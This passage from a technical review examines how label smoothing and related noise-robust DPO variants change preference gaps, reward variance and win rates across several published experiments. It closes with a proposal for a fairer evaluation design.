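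If nearly all likely responses get the same reward, reinforcement learning has only a weak signal for making one more probable than another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the rewards. Halving every gap between rewards quarters the variance, which raises this lower bound by about 60%. They also show, in a simplified model where each response has its own parameter, that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, while another that orders almost no pairs correctly makes it fast.

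One of their experiments comes close to a direct test of shrinking. They used a strong reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and called its scores the true reward. They then moved these scores closer together without changing their order, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the compressed scores. For comparison, they trained the same model with five ordinary reward models. These ordered only 59% to 66% of its samples correctly but had three to six times the variance of the compressed scores. The true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed scores than with the less accurate models. Across all the runs, the rise after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own samples. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy in which accuracy was measured on other responses as well.

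Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With the ordinary reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. A compressed but well-ordered reward therefore slows training without necessarily making the final policy worse.

Razin and colleagues put all rewards on the same scale before training, so their results are not evidence against multiplying every reward by the same number. A developer can undo that by rescaling. Uneven compression is harder to undo. Rescaling the smoothed gaps to return the 99% preference to its original 46 nats would give the 60% preference 7.0 nats instead of 4.1, and training would then overemphasize subtle differences. Under the worst-case penalty at ρ = 0.1, if no preference between a prompt's responses exceeds 65%, their rewards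 have no variance, and rescaling can't restore it.

### True ties and pairs that only look tied

Losing those differences is an improvement if the responses are equally good. The correct gap is then zero, but a model trained only on clear preferences can produce one far from zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations of each sentence formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tie. After DPO training on the clear pairs alone, the scaled gap on new ties averaged only 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, and the model preferred one translation with near certainty in most of the ties.

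Adding the ties to the training data, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, reduced this false confidence. However, it also shrank the gaps on the clear pairs and made the translations worse. Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow a tie as a third outcome. In one of them, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. Apart from a constant, its losses are

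$$\text{win: } -\log\sigma(\beta h - \alpha), \qquad \text{tie: } -\log\sigma(\beta h - \alpha) - \log\sigma(-\beta h - \alpha),$$

where α is the threshold for noticing a difference. The loss for a win is the ODPO loss with an offset of α. The loss for a tie is the uniform-label penalty with the same offset inside each term. Training therefore widens the gap on clear pairs and shrinks it on ties, as these results on new translations at β = 0.1 show.

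| Training | Scaled gap on clear pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Scaled gap on ties, mean ± standard deviation | Clear pairs recognized | Ties recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper loss, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The Rao-Kupper loss also avoided the drop in translation quality. These results support applying the uniform-label penalty to ties, but they don't support applying it equally to every pair. Finding the ties is difficult. For a summarization dataset without quality scores, Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as a tie.

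A small gap can also mean that a model hasn't yet learned a real difference. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) used an already trained model to measure the gap on every pair in four datasets, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. In more than two-thirds of cases, these models did better than models trained on the full dataset. If the selected pairs had all been true ties, the models would have learned nothing from their labels. But the smallest gaps include negative ones, where the first model disagreed with the label, so the result doesn't show how useful the near-ties were by themselves.

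This creates a risk for DPO-PRO when its soft labels come from a reward model, one of the sources that Kim and colleagues suggest. If the reward model doesn't detect a difference that people see, its soft label will be close to 50%. The penalty will hold the gap at zero, and the new model won't learn the difference either. A label near 50% is much better evidence of a tie when it is the vote share from many people.

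### A safety violation among matters of style

Smoothing does the most damage when a rare but clear difference competes with several minor ones. Suppose 99.9% of people prefer a safe response to one with dangerous instructions, while 80% prefer a clearer layout, 80% a warmer tone and 80% a better length. The model learns the value of each difference from separate pairs and adds the values, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. It then has to compare a plain, safe response with a dangerous one that is better on all three points of style.

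| Method, starting from β = 0.1 | Lead from safety (nats) | Lead from three points of style (nats) | Implied preference for the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.1 | 41.6 | 94% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 21.9 | 31.4 | 28% |
| Worst-case penalty, ρ = 0.1 | 45.0 | 21.7 | 91% |
| β raised to 0.145 | 47.6 | 28.7 | 94% |

Smoothing reverses the preference because it shrinks the safety gap by more than two-thirds but the gap for each point of style by only a quarter. The violation now counts as much as about two points of style, instead of the five it should. A test that counts correctly ordered pairs could miss this, since the model still orders every training pair correctly and the new combination may rarely come up.

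The example is deliberately unfavorable to smoothing, because it gives the dangerous response every advantage in style and assumes that the data contain thousands of labels on similar violations. With only a hundred labels, all in agreement, nobody could tell a 99.9% preference from a 99% one, and plain DPO would set no finite target for the gap. A developer who knows which pairs involve safety can also use a smaller ε for those pairs. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the largest possible target from 22 to 69 nats.

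If style isn't involved, smoothing may do little harm. At β = 0.1, a gap of 21.9 nats still makes the violation about 3 billion times less likely relative to the safe response. The cap matters more at a higher β. If the reference model writes a violation 1% of the time, then at β = 1 the full preference would reduce this to 0.001%, and the smoothed preference to 0.11%.

### Lost similarities in image classifiers

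Researchers have studied the side effects of label smoothing most closely in image classifiers. A classifier's scores for the wrong classes contain information about similarity. A photo of a toy poodle should get a higher score for "miniature poodle" than for "tench", a fish. Smoothing trains the network to make all the wrong classes equally probable. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that this virtually erases the information about similarity.

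The loss of information shows up in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with another regularizer (0.59% compared with 0.67%), but its student made more errors than the other teacher's student (0.91% compared with 0.74%). Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two classes' scores carried about which training image the network had seen. Late in training, it carried little more than one bit, just enough to identify which of the two classes the image belonged to.

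Smoothing improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the average difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 15 percentage points to 2.4. But dividing all the scores of a network trained without smoothing by 1.9 reduced the difference to 2.1, and kept the scores' order and relative sizes the same. The same correction can be applied to implied preferences, although it changes only the stated probabilities, not the text the model writes. Good calibration alone is therefore a weak reason to smooth.

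*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that smoothing only loses information. It reproduces the finding that smoothing makes a network's representations of examples from the same class more alike, but also finds that smoothing moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish.

Only part of this applies to preference training. A comparison has two outcomes, so there are no other wrong answers to make equally probable. The one-bit result does have a counterpart when each pair has one hard label and the model reaches every smoothed target. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, every gap is then 22 nats in size, and only its sign carries information, namely which response won. However, Müller and colleagues link the loss of information to near-perfect accuracy on the training data, and they leave open what happens in translation, where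 training accuracy was around 80%. Even their image classifiers showed a full range of confidence on new images. The finding therefore matters mainly for long runs on hard labels.

### Knowing when not to trust a preference

Someone might use the size of the gap to decide which pairs to send to human raters, or which self-generated labels to keep. Selective classification uses confidence in a similar way, with a classifier answering only when it is confident enough. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing made selective classification less reliable across several networks and tasks, even when it improved overall accuracy. In one test, they mixed ordinary photos with sketches, which the networks had not trained on, and looked at the 10% of images with the most confident predictions. A network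 trained without smoothing got 168 of these 9,088 images wrong. Networks trained with image-style smoothing of 0.1 and 0.3 got 470 and 905 wrong, and most of these errors were on sketches.

Their explanation also works for two outcomes. On average, smoothing changes the gradient weight on a preference pair from $p - \sigma(\beta h)$ to

$$p - \sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon(2p-1).$$

Suppose a model favors the first response by 22 nats in two pairs. In one pair, 90% of people agree with the model, so smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the weight by 0.08 and shrinks the gap. In the other, only 10% agree, so smoothing raises the weight by 0.08 and slows the correction of the mistake. The model loses confidence in its correct preference and keeps more confidence in its wrong one, which makes the size of the gap a worse guide to whether the model is right. The problem would disappear if training continued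 until the model fit both targets, but Xia and colleagues stress that a model seldom fits all of its data equally well.

The experiments also included small tests with two classes, the closest setting to preference pairs. With smoothing equivalent to ε = 0.3, a network that judged movie reviews made fewer errors overall but was worse at deciding when to abstain. The effect was weaker on two datasets of customer records, perhaps because the networks fit this simpler data well. Those two tests contained few errors, so their results are imprecise. None of the experiments involved preferences between responses.

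For image classifiers, Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by dividing each image's scores by their overall size before comparing confidence. This doesn't work for preference pairs. Once centered on zero, the two scores in a pair are equal and opposite, so dividing them by their size gives every pair the same confidence.

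## What happens in experiments, with clean labels and with noisy ones

In most head-to-head tests, judges have liked text from models trained with label smoothing less than text from plain DPO, whether the labels were original or deliberately corrupted. But when the same studies also test how well the models order pairs of responses, smoothing often does as well as DPO or better. Most of the tests also use a single value of β for every loss, so it is hard to tell whether a loss that does poorly is bad or just badly tuned.

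### Movie reviews with 40% of the labels flipped

In the earliest of these tests, from 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had a GPT-2 Large model write four continuations for the opening of each movie review. They scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier and, in each pair, labeled the more positive one as preferred. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random, and trained on 10,000 pairs at β = 0.1. They then used the same classifier to score the trained models' reviews from 0 to 1.

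In the clean data, the more positive review always wins. After the flips, it wins 60% of the time, so each loss has a different target gap. The table assumes that cDPO and rDPO used the true flip rate.

| Loss | Target gap (nats) | Score after 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
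| Hinge (SLiC) | 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | no limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

By the end of training, the scores follow the target gaps almost exactly. A gap of 0.8 nats only doubles the odds of a positive review relative to a negative one, while 4.1 nats multiplies them by 58. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99, so rDPO recovered all of the score lost to the flipped labels.

The task suits rDPO unusually well. The label flips are random, their rate is known, and nobody disagrees about the goal, so the gap between the two responses should be as wide as possible. The ranking of DPO and cDPO also depends on when training stops, since DPO was well behind at 400 steps. DPO's unstable score may come from the learning rate of 0.001, which is 100 times the rate in the 2026 studies below.

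### Why smoothing helped a separate reward model

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also tried the older RLHF approach on the same reviews. They trained a reward model on the flipped labels, then used its scores to train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The final score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. They describe these results as similar to the DPO ones, but smoothing helped here.

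A likely reason is that DPO's gaps directly set how often the model writes each response, while a reward model's scores are used in a second round of training, with PPO. PPO can keep making high-scoring reviews more likely even if the scores are close together. Every clean label in this dataset is equally certain, so smoothing shrinks all the score differences by about the same factor, and PPO can still favor the higher-scoring reviews. Smoothing may also have improved the reward model's ranking by keeping it from fitting the wrong labels too closely.

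The learning rate is another possible reason. The reward model trained at about a seventieth of the rate used for DPO, so the two tests differ in more than the use of the gap. Measuring how well each reward model ordered clean, held-out pairs would help decide between these explanations.

### Training on the original labels

With no added flips, smoothing has usually done slightly worse than DPO. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 45.78% over the starting model, compared with 39.16% for cDPO and 51.20% for rDPO. The methods ranked in the same order on GPT-2 Large. They chose ε = 0.1 because it gave rDPO the best accuracy among four values, then reused it for cDPO, which may have needed a different one.

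Cho and colleagues compared cDPO with DPO on three models and seven benchmarks, with a reward model as judge. DPO won in 18 of the 21 combinations, and cDPO's average win rate against it was 46.1%. These results aren't conclusive, because they come from only three pairs of training runs, and one lucky DPO run would shift seven of them at once.

Chance could account for much of the difference. Cho and colleagues retrained DPO with three random seeds and compared the resulting models with one fixed DPO run. On 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the retrained models had an average win rate of 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The three cDPO models scored 46.8%, 49.2% and 48.6% on the same prompts, so any loss from smoothing there was no larger than a change of seed might produce. On AlpacaEval 2, the cDPO models scored between 44.8% and 46.3%, somewhat below the 47.6% average for retrained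 DPO.

### Soft labels with and without a stopping point

A test from 2024 comes closer to isolating the effect of a finite target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways of using a soft label $p$, the probability that the first response wins. One is the usual soft-label loss, which the paper calls cDPO although each pair has its own label. The other, GDPO, multiplies the scaled gap by $2p-1$:

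$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\beta h\big), \qquad \text{weight} = (2p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2p-1)\,\beta h\big).$$

Both losses have a gradient weight of $p - \tfrac12$ when the gap is zero. They differ only when the gap is nonzero. The table shows their weights for a label of 75% at β = 0.1, along with DPO's weight for a hard label.

| Gap (nats) | DPO, hard label | Soft-label DPO | GDPO |
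|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 22 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 46 | 0.01 | −0.24 | 0.05 |

Soft-label DPO stops widening the gap between the two responses at 11 nats, where the implied preference equals the label. GDPO's gradient starts out equally small but never reaches zero, and at a gap of 22 nats it is larger than DPO's. If the label is exactly 50%, the pair contributes no gradient in GDPO, while soft-label DPO brings the gap back to zero.

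The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. The hard labels for DPO came from rounding those soft labels, so all three methods learned from the same judgments. These are the win rates against responses written by PaLM 2-L.

| Dataset | DPO | Soft-label DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
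| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, strong labels removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Everyday plans, more weak labels than strong | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Soft labels hurt DPO most where strong labels were missing, which is also where its target gaps were smallest. Switching to soft labels did less harm to IPO, which has a finite target even with hard labels. The switch lowered IPO's win rate on four of the datasets and raised it on two.

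Soft-label DPO nevertheless had the highest average accuracy of the three methods at predicting preferences, across both pairs like those in training and unfamiliar ones. All three did well on the familiar pairs, but DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% when one of the two responses came from GPT-4 instead of a person.

The paper explains the mismatch with a toy problem of 100 possible actions. The training data are concentrated around two actions, one of which has a low reward. Soft-label DPO learns the preferences accurately, but it stays close enough to the training data that its most likely action is still a poor one. DPO and GDPO exaggerate the preferences, so their most likely action is a better one. The same can happen in a language model that always writes its most likely next token, as the models in these tests did.

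In other words, overconfidence helped because it offset a strong pull toward the reference model. Lowering β would weaken that pull without distorting the preferences. The paper plots its β sweep only for DPO and GDPO, from 0.1 to 0.5, and DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value. Soft-label DPO might have caught up at an even lower β.

### Flipped labels in 2026

Luo and colleagues ran a more careful test of random flips, with three seeds for each setting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs at β = 0.01 and used the true flip rate in both cDPO and rDPO. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's responses with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, so 50% means the method did as well as clean-label DPO. The last column gives accuracy in ordering clean, held-out pairs.

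| Method | Win rate, 10% flipped | Win rate, 20% flipped | Win rate, 30% flipped | Accuracy, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

With 30% of the preference labels flipped, ranking the methods by accuracy gives almost the reverse of ranking them by win rate. cDPO was the most accurate at telling good responses from bad ones, but its own responses had the lowest win rate.

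The target gaps again fit the win rates of the first three methods. If everyone agrees about a pair and 30% of such labels are flipped, the target at β = 0.01 is 85 nats for DPO and 32 for cDPO, while rDPO has no finite target. cDPO trailed DPO by less than a point at every flip rate after one pass through the data. After two passes it trailed by 2 to 5 points, as expected if more of its gaps were nearing their targets.

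Smoothing also changes the relative influence of flipped and correct labels. Suppose a model correctly favors one response by 22 nats. DPO gives a flipped label 1.25 times the weight of a correct one. Under cDPO with ε = 0.3, the ratio is 1.75, because subtracting 0.3 from both weights removes a larger share of the smaller one. Under rDPO, it is 1.09. This ratio matters even with an optimizer like AdamW, which largely cancels changes in overall gradient size.

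Luo and colleagues also ran a simple simulation of comparisons for which they knew the true preferences. At each flip rate, DPO and cDPO made nearly identical errors in the direction of the learned preferences, which determines how they order responses. But cDPO made larger errors in the size of the preferences, because smoothing weakened them. With clean labels, its overall error was 0.239, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

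### Repairing labels or learning more

The last two methods in the table trained on flipped labels and still beat DPO trained on clean ones. Repairing the labels can't fully explain this, because even a perfect repair would only recover the clean labels. Some of the gain probably comes from learning more from the same data. A second pass over the clean data raised DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50%, so DPO could still improve after the first.

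PLC-DPO compares each pair's gap with a running average to estimate whether the pair's label is correct, reversed or close to a tie. It then mixes three losses: DPO on the recorded label, DPO on the opposite label, and a tie loss of $\log(1+e^{|\beta h|})$. Only the tie loss always pulls the gap toward zero.

When Cho and colleagues removed the tie loss, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 57.6%. Removing the reversed-label loss lowered it to 51.6%. Most of the benefit came from reversing labels, though these differences may be larger than usual because they chose the four benchmarks that showed the clearest trend.

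It is less clear whether the method reverses the right labels. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly across flipped and unflipped pairs, so when 30% of pairs were flipped, they received 30% of the correction. Cho and colleagues report better detection with 20% of labels flipped, where the average weight on reversing a label was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest.

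Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with exact ties, labeled at random. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. A penalty on strong preferences should help most in this setting, but the test didn't include cDPO or separate the tie loss's effect from that of the rest of the method.

Real disagreement among raters was harder to detect. On MultiPref, PLC-DPO's average weight on the tie loss was 8.1% for pairs on which all raters agreed and 10.0% for pairs that raters most often called a tie. The difference is statistically significant but small, so a model's own gaps only weakly predict which choices people find close.

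### When the labels point the wrong way

DPO-PRO, which assumes the least favorable label probability within a range, has had mixed results. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback with soft labels from a reward model, and added noise by replacing each label $q$ with $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha(1-q)$. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the dataset's preferred response.

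| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80% | 28.23% | 21.77% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56% | 27.76% | 22.02% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31% | 27.70% | 23.21% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20% | 27.04% | 24.06% |

The paper says that DPO-PRO did better than the other methods on this measure at every noise level, but at α = 0.3 DPO beat all three versions of DPO-PRO. With clean labels, a small radius ρ helped and a large one hurt.

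The result at α = 0.6 is weak evidence of robustness. The formula turns a 100% preference into 40% and a 75% preference into 45%, so every label except an exact tie favors the worse response. A model therefore does better the less it learns from these labels. At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO has a target gap of zero whenever the soft label is between 35% and 65%, and at α = 0.6 all the labels are in that range, so it trained the model to stay where it started. The win rate rises steadily with ρ because a larger radius makes the model ignore more of the misleading labels.

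At α = 0.3, the noise doesn't change which response any label prefers. The noise formula equals $\alpha + (1-2\alpha)q$, which is label smoothing with ε = 0.3. If the DPO baseline used these soft labels directly, as the paper's version of the loss implies, the DPO row is itself a test of smoothing. The win rate fell by 1.6 points when judged by the reward model and by 7.6 points when judged by GPT-4o mini.

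In a second experiment, a Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers in India. GPT-4o mini compared each pair of functions ten times to produce a soft label. With clean labels, DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1) had a win rate of 35.3% and DPO had 55.0%. With noisy labels (α = 0.3), DPO-PRO had 63.9% and DPO had 45.0%.

DPO-PRO thus improved by almost 29 points when its labels got worse. With clean labels, it applies no penalty to unanimous pairs. The noise lowers their labels from 100% to 70%, and DPO-PRO then holds their gaps close to zero. Learning less from these pairs might explain the improvement, but if learning less helped in this task, DPO-PRO should also have beaten DPO on clean labels. The dataset has only 190 prompts, so chance may have played a large part.

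### One β for every loss

The value of β was 0.01 in both 2026 papers, 0.1 for the movie reviews and 0.25 for DPO-PRO. With ε = 0.1, the target gap for a single label is 220 nats at β = 0.01, 22 at β = 0.1 and 8.8 at β = 0.25. The same amount of smoothing could therefore be barely noticeable in one study and restrictive in another.

Giving two losses the same β doesn't make the comparison fair either. In the test by Luo and colleagues, with 30% of the labels flipped, cDPO had a target of 32 nats and DPO had a target of 85. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0038 for cDPO alone would have raised its target to 85. Nobody ran that version, but it might have brought the win rates much closer.

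Lowering β also weakens each training push, which Kruzhilov's 2026 paper on the two scales in DPO helps to explain. β sets both the preference scale, which is how many nats correspond to a given preference, and the optimization scale, which is the size of each push. Reducing β to 0.0038 would shrink the initial push by more than half. With some optimizers, the run would then need a higher learning rate or more steps to reach the new target. If a sweep varies only β, slow training can therefore look like a bad target.

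GDPO shows how much the choice of β can matter. Its best β was 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO. But GDPO multiplies β by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the label, so labels between 70% and 90% give an effective coefficient between 0.12 and 0.24, much closer to DPO's best value. In Tang and colleagues' earlier comparison, six losses performed similarly once β varied widely, which also suggests that some of the reported differences come from tuning.

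### Familiar judges and artificial mistakes

The choice of judge can also favor a method. In the movie-review and PaLM 2 tests, the model that supplied the training labels also graded the results. A method that exaggerates that model's preferences will tend to score well, whether or not people would agree with the grades.

Cho and colleagues checked some of their results with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 76.9% with the reward model as judge and 61.3% with Claude. ROPO's was 71.9% with the reward model and 55.0% with Claude. Both methods still beat DPO, but by much less. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, changing the judge reversed a result. With clean labels, DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.008 led DPO by 2.8 points with the reward model as judge and trailed it by 0.5 points with GPT-4o mini.

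Random flips also differ from real disagreement in that they affect close and obvious pairs equally often, while people disagree mostly about close ones. A flipped label also has a correct value, which researchers can restore for the final evaluation. Evaluating this way favors methods that widen the gap toward the majority's choice, such as rDPO, although the same widening would overstate a preference on which people disagree.

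### A fair test

A fairer test would start with pairs that each have about 30 human votes. It would train on one vote per pair, as in most real datasets, so that the labels contain natural disagreement. It would use half of the remaining votes to sort held-out pairs into close and clear ones, and the other half to score the models. Using the same votes for both would make some close pairs look clearer than they are.

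A fair comparison would sweep β, learning rate and training length separately for each loss, with several seeds. It should include plain DPO with a higher β and plain DPO stopped early. If label smoothing can't beat these two, its benefit comes from learning less, and a developer can get that more simply with either of them.

The researchers would then compare models at the same KL divergence from the reference model, measured on each model's own samples. Otherwise, a loss can get a higher win rate just because its default settings move the model further from the reference. They could plot win rate against divergence for each loss and compare the curves at the same divergence. The judge should be a group of people or a model that had no part in the labeling.

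Experiments should report accuracy separately for close and clear pairs, because an average can hide a loss on one behind a gain on the other. They should also compare accuracy with the highest achievable score. If 55% of people prefer a response, even a perfect model will match a new voter only 55% of the time. The average gap for each group would show how strongly the model prefers one response, which accuracy doesn't measure. At equal KL divergence, a useful penalty should leave smaller gaps than plain DPO on close pairs while keeping most of the gap on clear ones.

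Such a test also needs about 4,900 comparisons, one per prompt, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in win rate, before allowing for variation between seeds. With Vicuna's 80 prompts, the difference would have to be about 16 points for the same chance of detection.
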